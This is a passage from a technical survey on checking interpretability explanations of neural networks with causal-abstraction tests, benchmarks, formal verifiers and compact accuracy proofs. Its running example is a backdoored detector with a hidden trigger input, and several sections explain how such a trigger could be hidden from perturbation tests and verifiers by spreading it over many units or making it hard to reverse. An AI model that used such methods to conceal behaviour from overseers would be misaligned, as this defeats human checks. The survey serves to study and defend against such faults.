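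The two allowed inputs are pressing both buttons and pressing neither, and an experimenter can leave the relay alone, force it open or force it closed. If the experimenter leaves it alone, pressing both buttons starts the motor and pressing neither does not, as the high-level model predicts. If the experimenter forces the relay, its position determines whether the motor runs in both models. The models agree on all six combinations, so the abstraction is exact. But the right button has no effect on the motor, so pressing only the left one starts the motor, although the high-level model predicts that it will stay off.

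One reply is to restrict the model to cases where both buttons are in the same position. Every prediction is correct under that condition, and a guarantee limited to it is valid, for instance if a metal bar joins the buttons. But the model is still wrong about which button starts the motor, even in the two cases it predicts correctly. People study mechanisms partly to predict what will happen in new situations, and this model's predictions are wrong when the buttons are in different positions.

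Another reply is that no test on a limited set of inputs can guarantee anything about other inputs. If a high-level model fits a system on a thousand inputs, we can always describe a second system that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on the next one. Both systems pass the same tests, so predicting behavior on the next input requires an assumption that rules out the second system.

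This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify the map. Without pressing either button, anyone could trace the wires and see that the right one leads only to the lamp. The test of agreement didn't use this information. A network's weights are a complete wiring diagram, so a researcher doesn't have to guess which of two possible systems they have.

Researchers rarely state such assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five papers used a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two. Three others did so with caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. A second audit, of 30 papers,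 also found no dedicated sections, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it provides little evidence about the main text. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it failed.

### Disturbing the components left out

A high-level model that ignores some of a network's components implies that they don't matter. An experimenter can test this by changing them. In the detector system, an experimenter who knows where T is needs only one test, setting T to 1.

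Someone who doesn't know to test T can set all the unmapped components to random values at once. If each is either 0 or 1, T will be 1 in half the runs on average, and the chance of missing the fault in ten runs is 1 in 1,024. Testing random inputs instead would take about 3.1 million runs for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Disturbing the unmapped components can therefore reveal a fault in far fewer runs than testing more inputs.

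The advantage depends on how the network stores the trigger. Suppose that instead of a single T, the detector has 20 units, each of which turns on if one bit of the input matches u*, and it outputs 1 only if all 20 are on. Setting these units to random values turns on all 20 once in 2^20 runs on average, no more often than random inputs would. Someone who wanted to hide a trigger could store it this way.

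The test can also raise false alarms. In a system where T is 0 on every input, no input produces an unsafe output, but forcing T to 1 still does. This failure matters only if an attacker can write to the activations, because a user who can only type cannot cause it. Before drawing a conclusion from a bad score, an engineer has to determine whether any input can produce the disturbed state.

### A benchmark with known explanations

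Méloux and colleagues tested how well different measures recognise wrong explanations, using ten systems for which people already agree on a good high-level account. These include simulated gas particles, described by the gas laws; simulated predators and prey, described by the standard population equations; a gene network; electronic circuits; and the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The only neural network is a transformer whose weights the Tracr compiler produced from a known program. For each system, they wrote the abstraction map by hand and made broken versions in which the explanation no longer holds.

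They then applied more than thirty measures. Some compare only outputs, while others compare how sensitive the two models are to their inputs, what information they contain, or how they respond to interventions. The measures based on causal abstraction best separated valid explanations from broken ones and worked on the widest range of systems.

Six further experiments involved faults that ordinary runs don't reveal. In one, the real system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so the error in m cancels out. In another, the output is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of two unmapped variables, a and b, is 1. In ordinary runs a and b are always equal, so they seem irrelevant. To see their effect, an experimenter has to set them to different values while m is 0.

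Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, does this by sometimes overwriting the unmapped variables with random values. The high-level model contains no counterpart to such a change, so any shift in the result counts as error. The table shows which faults each measure detected:

| Fault in the explanation | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal abstraction error, mapped variables only | Causal abstraction error, unmapped variables too |
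|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource affects the prey population | No | No | Yes |
| Two unmapped variables form a backup path | No | No | Yes |
| An intermediate value is wrong but the error cancels | No | Yes | Yes |
| The explanation adds a causal link that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The explanation is wrong about a state no input produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The explanation omits a causal link that exists | No | Yes | Yes |

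None of the measures that only observe outputs, sensitivities or information detected the faults consistently.

Two of the results for interchange intervention accuracy are surprising. In the last experiment, the real system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from the input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 2, copying m gives y = 8 in the real system, but the explanation predicts 5, so by the usual definition the measure should detect this fault. It should also miss the fault in the unreachable state, because interchange interventions copy only values that inputs produce. The score of two out of six may therefore depend on how the benchmark implements the measure. The failures on the two hidden influences are easier to explain, since an ordinary interchange test doesn't intervene on the unmapped variables.

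"Detected" here also means only that a measure's scores differed significantly between the 100 times Méloux and colleagues ran it on the valid explanation and the 100 times they ran it on the broken one. A researcher studying a new network has no valid explanation for comparison, so must judge a single score on its own. For the wider benchmark, Méloux and colleagues did set fixed thresholds, counting errors up to 0.10 as valid and errors of at least 0.15 as invalid.

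### How many interventions the tests need

For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to tell the broken explanation from the valid one almost every time. The simulated gas needed more because its results vary more from run to run. In the experiment with the unreachable state, disturbing the unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into that state even when the explanation was valid. This raised the valid explanation's error and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one.

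The figure of 30 reflects the faults in the benchmark, most of which show up often. To see how this figure grows, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the numbers in sequences of length 2 to 15. The wrong explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was actually the smallest. In a sequence of length ℓ, this happens with probability 1/ℓ, and a calculation predicts that about 2.5ℓ interventions give a 95% chance of detection, or about 38 interventions for a sequence of length 15. The experimental results closely matched this linear prediction.

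The number of interventions needed therefore depended on how rare the fault was, not on the size of the network, which is encouraging for large models with common faults. By the same relationship, a fault that appears on one input in a million would take millions of interventions, as in the section on sampling, unless the tester can trigger it from inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues point out several limits. Their measure evaluates an explanation together with its map, and someone could still choose a map complicated enough to pass. All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic. Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have unmapped components, so the evidence for disturbing such components comes mostly from the six small experiments. In a typical account of a language model, by contrast, most of the network is unmapped.

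### Tests that accept different explanations

Interpretability researchers also use other tests, and an explanation can pass one and fail another. In causal scrubbing, the tester intervenes only on the network, replacing a component's activations with those from another input that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Components that are irrelevant under the explanation can receive activations from any input. If the explanation is right, the network's average performance stays the same.

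A local consistency test instead checks one step at a time. The researcher trains an explicit map for each high-level variable. At each step, running the network and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then running the high-level equation.

| Explanation | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component holds the entire input | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
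| The network has one circuit, when it has two copies and averages them | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |
| An invented circuit leads to an output that never changes | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

As an example of the first row, suppose a network checks two pairs of shapes for a match, with one unit for each pair. According to the explanation, each unit holds the entire input, and the answer is always "false" if the two units hold different inputs. Causal scrubbing then replaces a unit's value only with its value on an identical input, so nothing changes and the explanation passes. An interchange test copies one unit's value from a different input, and the network often answers "true" where the explanation predicts "false". The explanation also fails a local test, because no map can recover the entire input from a unit that stores only whether one pair matches.

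In the second row, the explanation mentions only one copy of the circuit. Each step it describes is correct on ordinary inputs, so a local test detects little error. Copying that circuit's value from another input moves the network's average only half as far as the explanation predicts. In the third row, the output is constant, so no internal change can affect it, and interchange tests and causal scrubbing compare only final outputs. A local test also examines the intermediate values, so it can show that the circuit doesn't exist.

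Causal scrubbing is stricter than the other tests in one respect, because when a component influences the output along several routes, the tester can use a different input for each. This creates combinations that ordinary interchange tests can't produce. The computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Causal scrubbing is also more lenient in that it compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

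For the detector, causal scrubbing would replace T with its value on another random input. That value is 1 only if the other input is u*, so the test would find the fault about once in a million runs, compared with once in two runs when T is set to a random value. Taking replacement values from real inputs avoids many of the false alarms that random values cause, but it makes a rare internal state as hard to find as the input that produces it.

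The tests also measure the same error differently. A local test adds up the errors of the individual steps, while the other two measure their effect on the output. In the previous section's example, where the system multiplies existing errors by 1.1 at each step, a hundred steps with an error of 0.01 each have a total local error of 1, but the final output can be wrong by 1,378. The local total can support a safety claim about the output only when combined with a bound on how much later steps amplify each error.

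## Sound over-approximation and circuits checked by verifiers

A sound over-approximation is a description that includes every behaviour of the real system, and perhaps others. Any property that holds for everything in the description also holds for the system, so even a simple description can support a guarantee without being close to the real system. For example, if a forecast puts tonight's temperature between 5 and 25 degrees, and the real temperature always falls within the forecast range, a farmer can rule out frost even though the forecast is vague.

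Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed this idea for computer programs in 1977 and called it abstract interpretation. An analyst runs the program once on a description of a set of inputs, such as "x is between −1 and 1", instead of on one input at a time. Each step must produce a description that covers every result the real step could give.

### A small interval calculation

Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One hidden unit computes a = max(x, 0), another computes b = max(−x, 0), and the output is a + b. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2. The actual output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The interval is twice as wide as necessary because the calculation treats a and b as independent, when at least one of them is always 0.

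This interval proves that the output never exceeds 3. It can't prove the true claim that the output stays below 1.5 or the false claim that it stays below 0.5. The analysis returns "unknown" for both, so a failed proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive causal abstraction. The square from the first section still applies, with sets in place of single states. One route runs the real network on every input in the set and summarises the results as an interval, here from 0 to 1. The other does the interval calculation and gives 0 to 2. Exact abstraction requires the two intervals to be equal, but soundness only requires the second to contain the first.

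*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) draws on abstract interpretation to propose axioms that a mechanistic explanation should satisfy. The axioms require the explanation to approximate the network step by step. Approximation is a form of closeness, so the axioms alone do not guarantee containment.

### Tighter bounds and splitting

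Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, have two main ways to tighten a loose bound. One is to track how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these limits cancels x and gives an output of at most 1, which is the true maximum.

The benefit of these linear bounds grows with network depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of them with plain intervals in networks that classify handwritten digits. The final bounds barely changed in a network with two layers of 256 units, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. All the final bounds remained sound.

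The other way is to split the problem into cases. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and the interval for the output shrinks to [0, 1]. The output interval is the same when x is between −1 and 0, so the two cases together prove the tighter bound. A verifier that keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample is complete, meaning it always gets an answer given enough time. But each split can double the number of pieces, and the problem is NP-complete for networks built from units like a and b, so no known method is fast in every case.

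Splitting works very well on the version of the detector with 20 units, each of which turns on if one bit of the input matches u*. The output is max(number of matches − 19, 0). The number of matches lies between 0 and 20, so the output could be anything from 0 to 1, and intervals alone can't show whether the detector is safe. The verifier can then split on the first bit. If that bit doesn't match, there are at most 19 matches and the output is 0, which proves safety for half of all inputs. Splitting the remaining inputs on each other bit in turn proves safety for every input except u*, which the verifier can run to see the unsafe output. This takes 20 splits, while random testing would take millions of runs.

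The verifier succeeds because it can read the equations. A designer who wanted to hide the trigger could make it depend on a calculation that is hard to reverse, like those used in cryptography. Splitting might then be no better than trying every input.

### Bounding what an explanation leaves out

A partial explanation of a network becomes sound if it comes with a proven limit on everything it omits. For each layer, we can write

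real output = explained output + remainder

and ask a verifier to prove that the remainder is never larger than ε for the inputs of interest. The earlier bound for errors that build up step by step then applies, with layers as the steps. It may be too large to use, though. An initial error of 0.01, stretched by 1.5 in each of 12 layers, becomes 0.01 × 1.5¹², or about 1.3, even if no later layer adds a remainder. If every layer also adds 0.01, the total reaches 3.9. To keep the final error below 0.1, the initial error and all 12 remainders would each have to be below about 0.00026.

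A single stretch factor gives a loose bound because it uses the worst case in every layer. A verifier can instead carry each remainder forward as an interval and use the range of values each unit takes in the chosen region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks made smaller by merging neurons. Suppose two neurons both stay between 0.4 and 0.5, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their joint contribution lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so a smaller network can replace both neurons with that interval. Its output is then a set that contains the original network's output.

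Guaranteeing that the original network satisfies a property requires two proofs, one that the smaller network satisfies it and one that the smaller network contains the original. Elboher and colleagues produce these proofs separately. Any safety claim based on a simplified model needs both, and interpretability research usually lacks the second.

If the smaller network is too coarse to prove the property, the verifier can restore some of the merged neurons and try again. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use this method to find input features that are enough to determine a classifier's answer, however the other features vary within a given range. They show that if the finer network merges only neurons that the coarser one had already merged, its set of possible outputs lies within the coarser network's set and still contains the original network's outputs.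 Anything proved with the coarser network therefore still holds after refinement. The method doesn't make the smaller network readable, because it merges neurons whether or not they mean anything to a person.

### Circuits that match a network over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verifiers to circuits. They keep the circuit's components, replace the activations of all the others with chosen values (patching), and require the output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's output. Researchers normally check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead define two properties that cover infinitely many cases:

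- A circuit is input-robust if the outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a region, with fixed patched values. The region consists of all inputs within a small distance of some chosen examples.
- A circuit is patching-robust if the outputs differ by at most δ on the chosen examples themselves, whichever input in a region supplies the patched values.

Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy containing only the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both parts receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the circuit runs on a chosen example while the full network runs on another input from the region, and the full network's activations for the non-circuit components are fed into the copy. The verifier then searches the region for a second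 input that moves the circuit's output too far from the full network's output on the chosen example.

To find a small circuit, the basic algorithm begins with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, starting from the last layers. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still passes.

### When larger circuits stay faithful

Adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In one of Hadad and colleagues' examples, a network has three hidden units, a = max(x, 0), b = max(x, 0) and c = x, and outputs a − b + c. Since a and b cancel, the output is x, and c alone is a perfectly faithful circuit if the other two units are set to 0. Adding a without b gives 2x for positive inputs. The basic algorithm fails to find the circuit with only c, because removing any one unit from the full network changes the output, so it keeps all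 three.

Hadad and colleagues prove that enlarging a circuit never breaks it under these conditions:

- the circuit passes both tests together, for every input in one region and every set of patched values from another
- the region that supplies the patched values includes the region of inputs
- activations that come from different inputs in the patching region can be freely combined, because some single input in that region produces each combination.

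When a component joins the circuit, its value comes from the current input instead of a patch. Under these conditions, the test of the smaller circuit already included that value as a patch, so the larger circuit cannot produce any output that the smaller one could not. The basic algorithm therefore always ends with a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit.

The last condition is hard to meet. In the example, a and b are always equal, so no input gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. The circuit c passes the combined test because patched values of a and b always cancel, but a and c together fail it. Units in a trained network also depend on shared inputs, so an engineer relying on the theorem has to show that their network meets this condition.

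### How the verified circuits compare

The experiments used four small image networks. One classifies small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), one handwritten digits (MNIST) and one German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Hadad and colleagues used the basic algorithm to look for circuits, once with a check on sampled inputs and once with the verifier, and then tested whether each circuit was input-robust. The circuits were made up of neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three.

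| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Robust, sampled | Robust, verified | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

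The verified circuits reach 100% by construction, since the algorithm accepts only removals that the verifier has proved safe. The sampled circuits matched the network on the images used to find them, but more than half failed on some input very close to those images. Avoiding these failures required only one to three more components on average but took thousands of times as long.

Patching gave a similar result. Circuits that researchers found by setting the other components to zero were patching-robust in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the network. With average activations instead of zeros, the range was 33% to 63%. These percentages exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the checks for CIFAR-10. The verified CIFAR-10 circuits for this test kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so they hardly simplified the network.

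Each certificate covers only a small set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues found a separate circuit for each group of three images from one class (or, for TaxiNet, three images with similarly accurate predictions), and in the CIFAR-10 test no pixel value could change by more than 0.015. When they increased the permitted change for MNIST from 0.005 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A circuit small enough to interpret may therefore be faithful only very near the examples used to find it.

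The main tests for the three classifiers also compared only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 for traffic signs. Two networks can give the correct class the same score and still predict different classes, because another class may score higher in one of them. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tried a stricter test that required all ten scores to match within 4. Only 6% of the sampled circuits passed, and the verified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons.

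A certified δ can replace the worst-case error in the margin argument, so a property that the circuit satisfies with enough margin also holds for the network throughout the region. But a verifier that can handle the joined pair can usually prove the property directly on the network alone, which is smaller. The circuit is therefore unnecessary for proving a single safety property. It is useful when an engineer wants to understand why the property holds, or to derive many properties from one certificate.

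In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checked a three-connection transformer circuit that chooses the right mark to close a quotation. The circuit includes an attention head that follows a symbolic program. A solver proved that the circuit gives the required result on every prompt in a fixed list of 1,280, that each connection is necessary, and that small changes to the final internal state don't alter the answer. On a similar task with brackets, a circuit extracted from an existing model was exact only if it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that, at scale, researchers have to build a verifiable object rather than hope to find one in a trained network.

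### Circuits that stay the same when the data change

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses "certified" in a different sense. Researchers find a circuit for a concept such as "crocodile" from a set of example images, and replacing a few of those images can produce a quite different circuit. Anani and colleagues certify which components are stable under such edits.

They delete each example with a fixed probability p, run an ordinary circuit-finding algorithm on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component goes into the circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of runs, and stays out if the algorithm rejects it in more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains, which also keeps the component out of the final circuit. The certificate covers up to r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where

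r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. An edit can affect a run only if the edited example escapes deletion. All five edited examples disappear in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs, so the edits can change the result in at most 41%. A component that the algorithm selected in more than 95% of runs therefore keeps at least 54%, which is still a majority. (The shares are themselves estimates from a finite number of runs, so the certificate also has a stated confidence.)

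Anani and colleagues' theorem states that the method's decision stays the same, but this argument shows only that the majority does. Suppose someone adds an example that makes the algorithm reject a component whenever the example is present. The example survives deletion in 10% of runs, so the share of runs that accept the component can fall from 100% to 90%. This is below the 95% threshold, so a new run of the method would abstain.

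The method works with any circuit-finding algorithm and needs no verifier, so it applies to much larger networks than Hadad and colleagues' method does. Anani and colleagues tested it on image networks and GPT-2 Small. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images, and up to 80% smaller on language tasks.

However, a circuit can be stable without agreeing with the network, since an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would get a perfect certificate. The accuracy results suggest that stable circuits are often better, but they are measurements on test data, so the certificate provides no value of δ for a safety claim.

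### The current reach of network verifiers

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what verifiers can handle. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, which Hadad and colleagues also used, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

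The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 Small. That count can mislead, because some of the problems for this network let only a single pixel change, and a network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool proved much about it. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark had only about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and the networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

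At the other extreme, some control networks have so few inputs that a verifier can cover their whole domain. In one benchmark, the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and the task is to check whether a safety certificate for a control system holds in every state within set bounds. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on which test inputs are chosen or how they are distributed.

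Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It timed out on 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for the worst network, which was a wider version of another one. Widening raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images with a correct and provably stable answer fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

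Memory is another limit, since the usual methods keep all the weights and bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two processors and got identical bounds with 34% to 39% less peak memory on wide networks. Duong, Shriver and colleagues divide the network instead, in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. In a simple case, the verifier proves that the first half always produces activations inside some set, then proves that the second half is safe for everything in that set. This set is a sound over-approximation of the first half's activations, and if it is too loose, the second proof fails.

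A sound method also needs a correct program. The 2026 results list 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote with AI coding tools, had none and came second. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check, and Elboher and colleagues also aim for such proofs. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while computers round at every step, so a network whose output is extremely close to a limit may cross it despite the proof.

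The claim to be verified is hard to write down for a language model. A verifier needs a region of inputs and a mathematical condition that defines an unsafe output. Small changes to pixel values form a natural region for images, but the prompts that people might type do not form a small region around a few examples. No known formula defines "dangerous advice" either. An engineer could train a second network to recognise it and verify the two networks together, but the proof would then cover only what the second network recognises as dangerous.

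## Proofs from partial explanations and the unexplained remainder

The verified circuits in the previous section match a network only on inputs very close to a few chosen ones. Some researchers instead use a human explanation of a small network to prove a minimum for its average accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a weaker guarantee but covers every input. The main difficulty is deciding what to assume about the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out.

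### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Max-of-K, a task in which the network reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiments K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions, and a direct path from the last number to the output. The 151 trained networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

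The researchers reverse-engineered one network and checked that their explanation also fitted the others. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, so in a sequence of three 12s and one 13, the 13 gets about 53% of the weight. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect.

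A guarantee based on this explanation combines a program, called the verifier, that reads a network's weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the verifier on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record of the run is the main part of the proof, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

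Two verifiers need no explanation. One tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes too long for larger networks. The other always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on accuracy but tells us nothing about the network. An explanation allows a verifier to prove a bound above zero with less computation than trying every input.

The head's weighted average allows the first reduction in the number of cases to check. If neither repeated 12s nor repeated 5s can stop the network from answering 13, no mixture of the two can either. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This leaves roughly 64³ (262,144) combinations, and the program assumes the least favourable order for each. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

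To avoid checking even that many combinations, they bound the parts of the network separately. They also replace the table of attention scores with its largest component, which is about 620 times as large as the next one. Whatever the approximation leaves out takes its worst possible value in the proof. The table shows the average bound for several of the 102 strategies they tried:

| Proof | Lower bound on accuracy | Approximate operations |
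|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Parts bounded separately, with the correction described below | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Parts bounded separately, without the correction | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Simplified attention table | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Simplified attention table and direct path | 61.0% | 2 million |
| The same, with the cheapest bound on the leftover errors | 28.3% | 2 million |

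The last three rows save little or no work overall, because Gross and colleagues found no cheap way to bound the copying step.

The correction that raises the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% accounts for quantities that cancel. Suppose f = −y and g = y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and we want the minimum of f + g. The true minimum is −0.1, because y cancels. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 and −0.1, a total of −10.1, because it uses y = 10 for f and y = 0 for g. If we first subtract g's average over z, which is y, from g and add it to f, the separate minima are 0 and −0.1, which sum to the true minimum. To apply this correction, we need to know which quantities vary strongly and which hardly vary, and we get this from the explanation.

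The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits. For proofs of the same type, networks whose attention table was closer to a single component tended to get higher bounds.

A bound of 95.3% holds with certainty, unlike an estimate from sampled inputs. But it doesn't show whether the network is right on the other 4.7% of inputs, and it assumes all inputs are equally likely. For the detector, a proof of 95% accuracy would be correct but would not rule out u*.

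### Modular addition and group operations

The Max-of-K networks lack a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of an ordinary transformer where individual neurons apply a non-linear function. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a network with an MLP of 512 neurons. The network adds two numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, and it represents the numbers as angles. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP doubles an angle, but they had shown this only by running the network on all 59² inputs.

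Yip and colleagues explain that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. The error depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so the program can bound it from the weights without running the network on any input. The time needed to compute the bound grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

For the non-linear part of the calculation in their main network, the bounds on the relative error are between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors are between 3% and 5%. Some rectangles overshoot the curve and others undershoot it, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much, so they added up the sizes of all the errors, which made the bounds much larger than the actual errors. The bounds also cover only this step and don't directly measure how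 often the whole network is right. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 clearly matched the basic pattern. Where the integral explanation fitted those networks well, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a verifier to compare rival explanations. Their networks receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier papers had explained such networks differently, one as multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements, and the other as working with certain subsets of the rearrangements, called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found extra structure that connects the two explanations.

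Their verifier receives the weights together with an explanation and applies the margin argument from the section on worst-case error:

- It uses the explanation to build an idealised network.
- For each input, it calculates how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its scores for all other answers.
- It bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
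- It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must be right on every input counted towards the bound. A false explanation can't push the bound above the true accuracy, because an idealised network based on it would be far from the real one and few inputs would pass. The verifier also identifies the inputs that pass, so an engineer could restrict the network to those.

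The idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run establishes its margin for all 14,400 inputs. The whole check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Over 100 networks, the average bound was 50.4%, but most results were close to either 100% or 0%. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds, they found that many did not follow the explanation. The 55% of networks that showed no such departure had an average bound of 91.7%.

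The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. An earlier paper had supported this explanation with intervention tests, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results from the same tests on a network for which the explanation could not hold. A high bound is therefore much better evidence for an explanation than those tests were. A low bound is weaker evidence against one, since the researchers may have turned a good explanation into a poor proof.

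Gross and colleagues mention related work on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. In that work, Michaud and colleagues automatically translate very small networks into programs. A guarantee would also need a proof that the program and the network agree.

Some networks follow a simple rule on almost every input. Jha's *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery* describes a network that differs from the parity rule (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd) on only a few hundred inputs. Its exact formula has 24,998 terms, so a test for exact equality rejects it. Jha instead uses a method from error-correcting codes. With 16 input bits, for example, any two parity rules disagree on at least 32,768 of the 65,536 inputs, so a network that disagrees with one rule on fewer than 16,384 inputs is closer to that rule than to any other. This method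 can certify which rule the network approximates, but the few hundred exceptions could still include the inputs that matter for safety.

All these networks are tiny. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) rate compact proofs highly as a way to judge explanations, because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. But they note that nobody yet knows how to apply the method to much larger models and still get informative bounds.

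### Small errors that add up

According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is compounding structureless errors. A network's weights contain many small, noise-like irregularities that no explanation accounts for. Each may be harmless, but a proof has to hold even if they combine in the worst possible way.

The attention table in the Max-of-K network is a product of four matrices. Simplifying this product causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately, without multiplying them out, would take less computation, but the worst-case error bound would then be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, making the accuracy bound useless.

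Each entry of the product is a sum over three intermediate indices with 32 values each, so it has 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the terms are all the same size, their sum is 32,768 times as large as one term when the signs all match, but typically only √32,768, or about 181, times as large when the signs are random. The worst-case bound is therefore roughly 181 times too large for noise of this kind, and each further multiplication by a matrix of this width would increase that factor almost sixfold.

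The same thing happens when many small terms affect one output. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. In the worst case they sum to 1. If they are independent with mean zero, each has a variance of at most 0.0001, so their sum has a variance of at most 0.01 and a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

With a safety margin of 0.5, the worst-case bound guarantees nothing. If the terms are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sum reaches 0.5 to e^(−12.5), or about four in a million. If we know only that the terms are uncorrelated, the limit rises to 4%. If every term has the largest possible variance, a correlation of just 0.1 between every pair raises the standard deviation of the sum from 0.1 to 0.33.

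Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation, or at least no human-readable one, for why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the problem. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with typical-case estimates.

### Bounding, resampling or presuming independence

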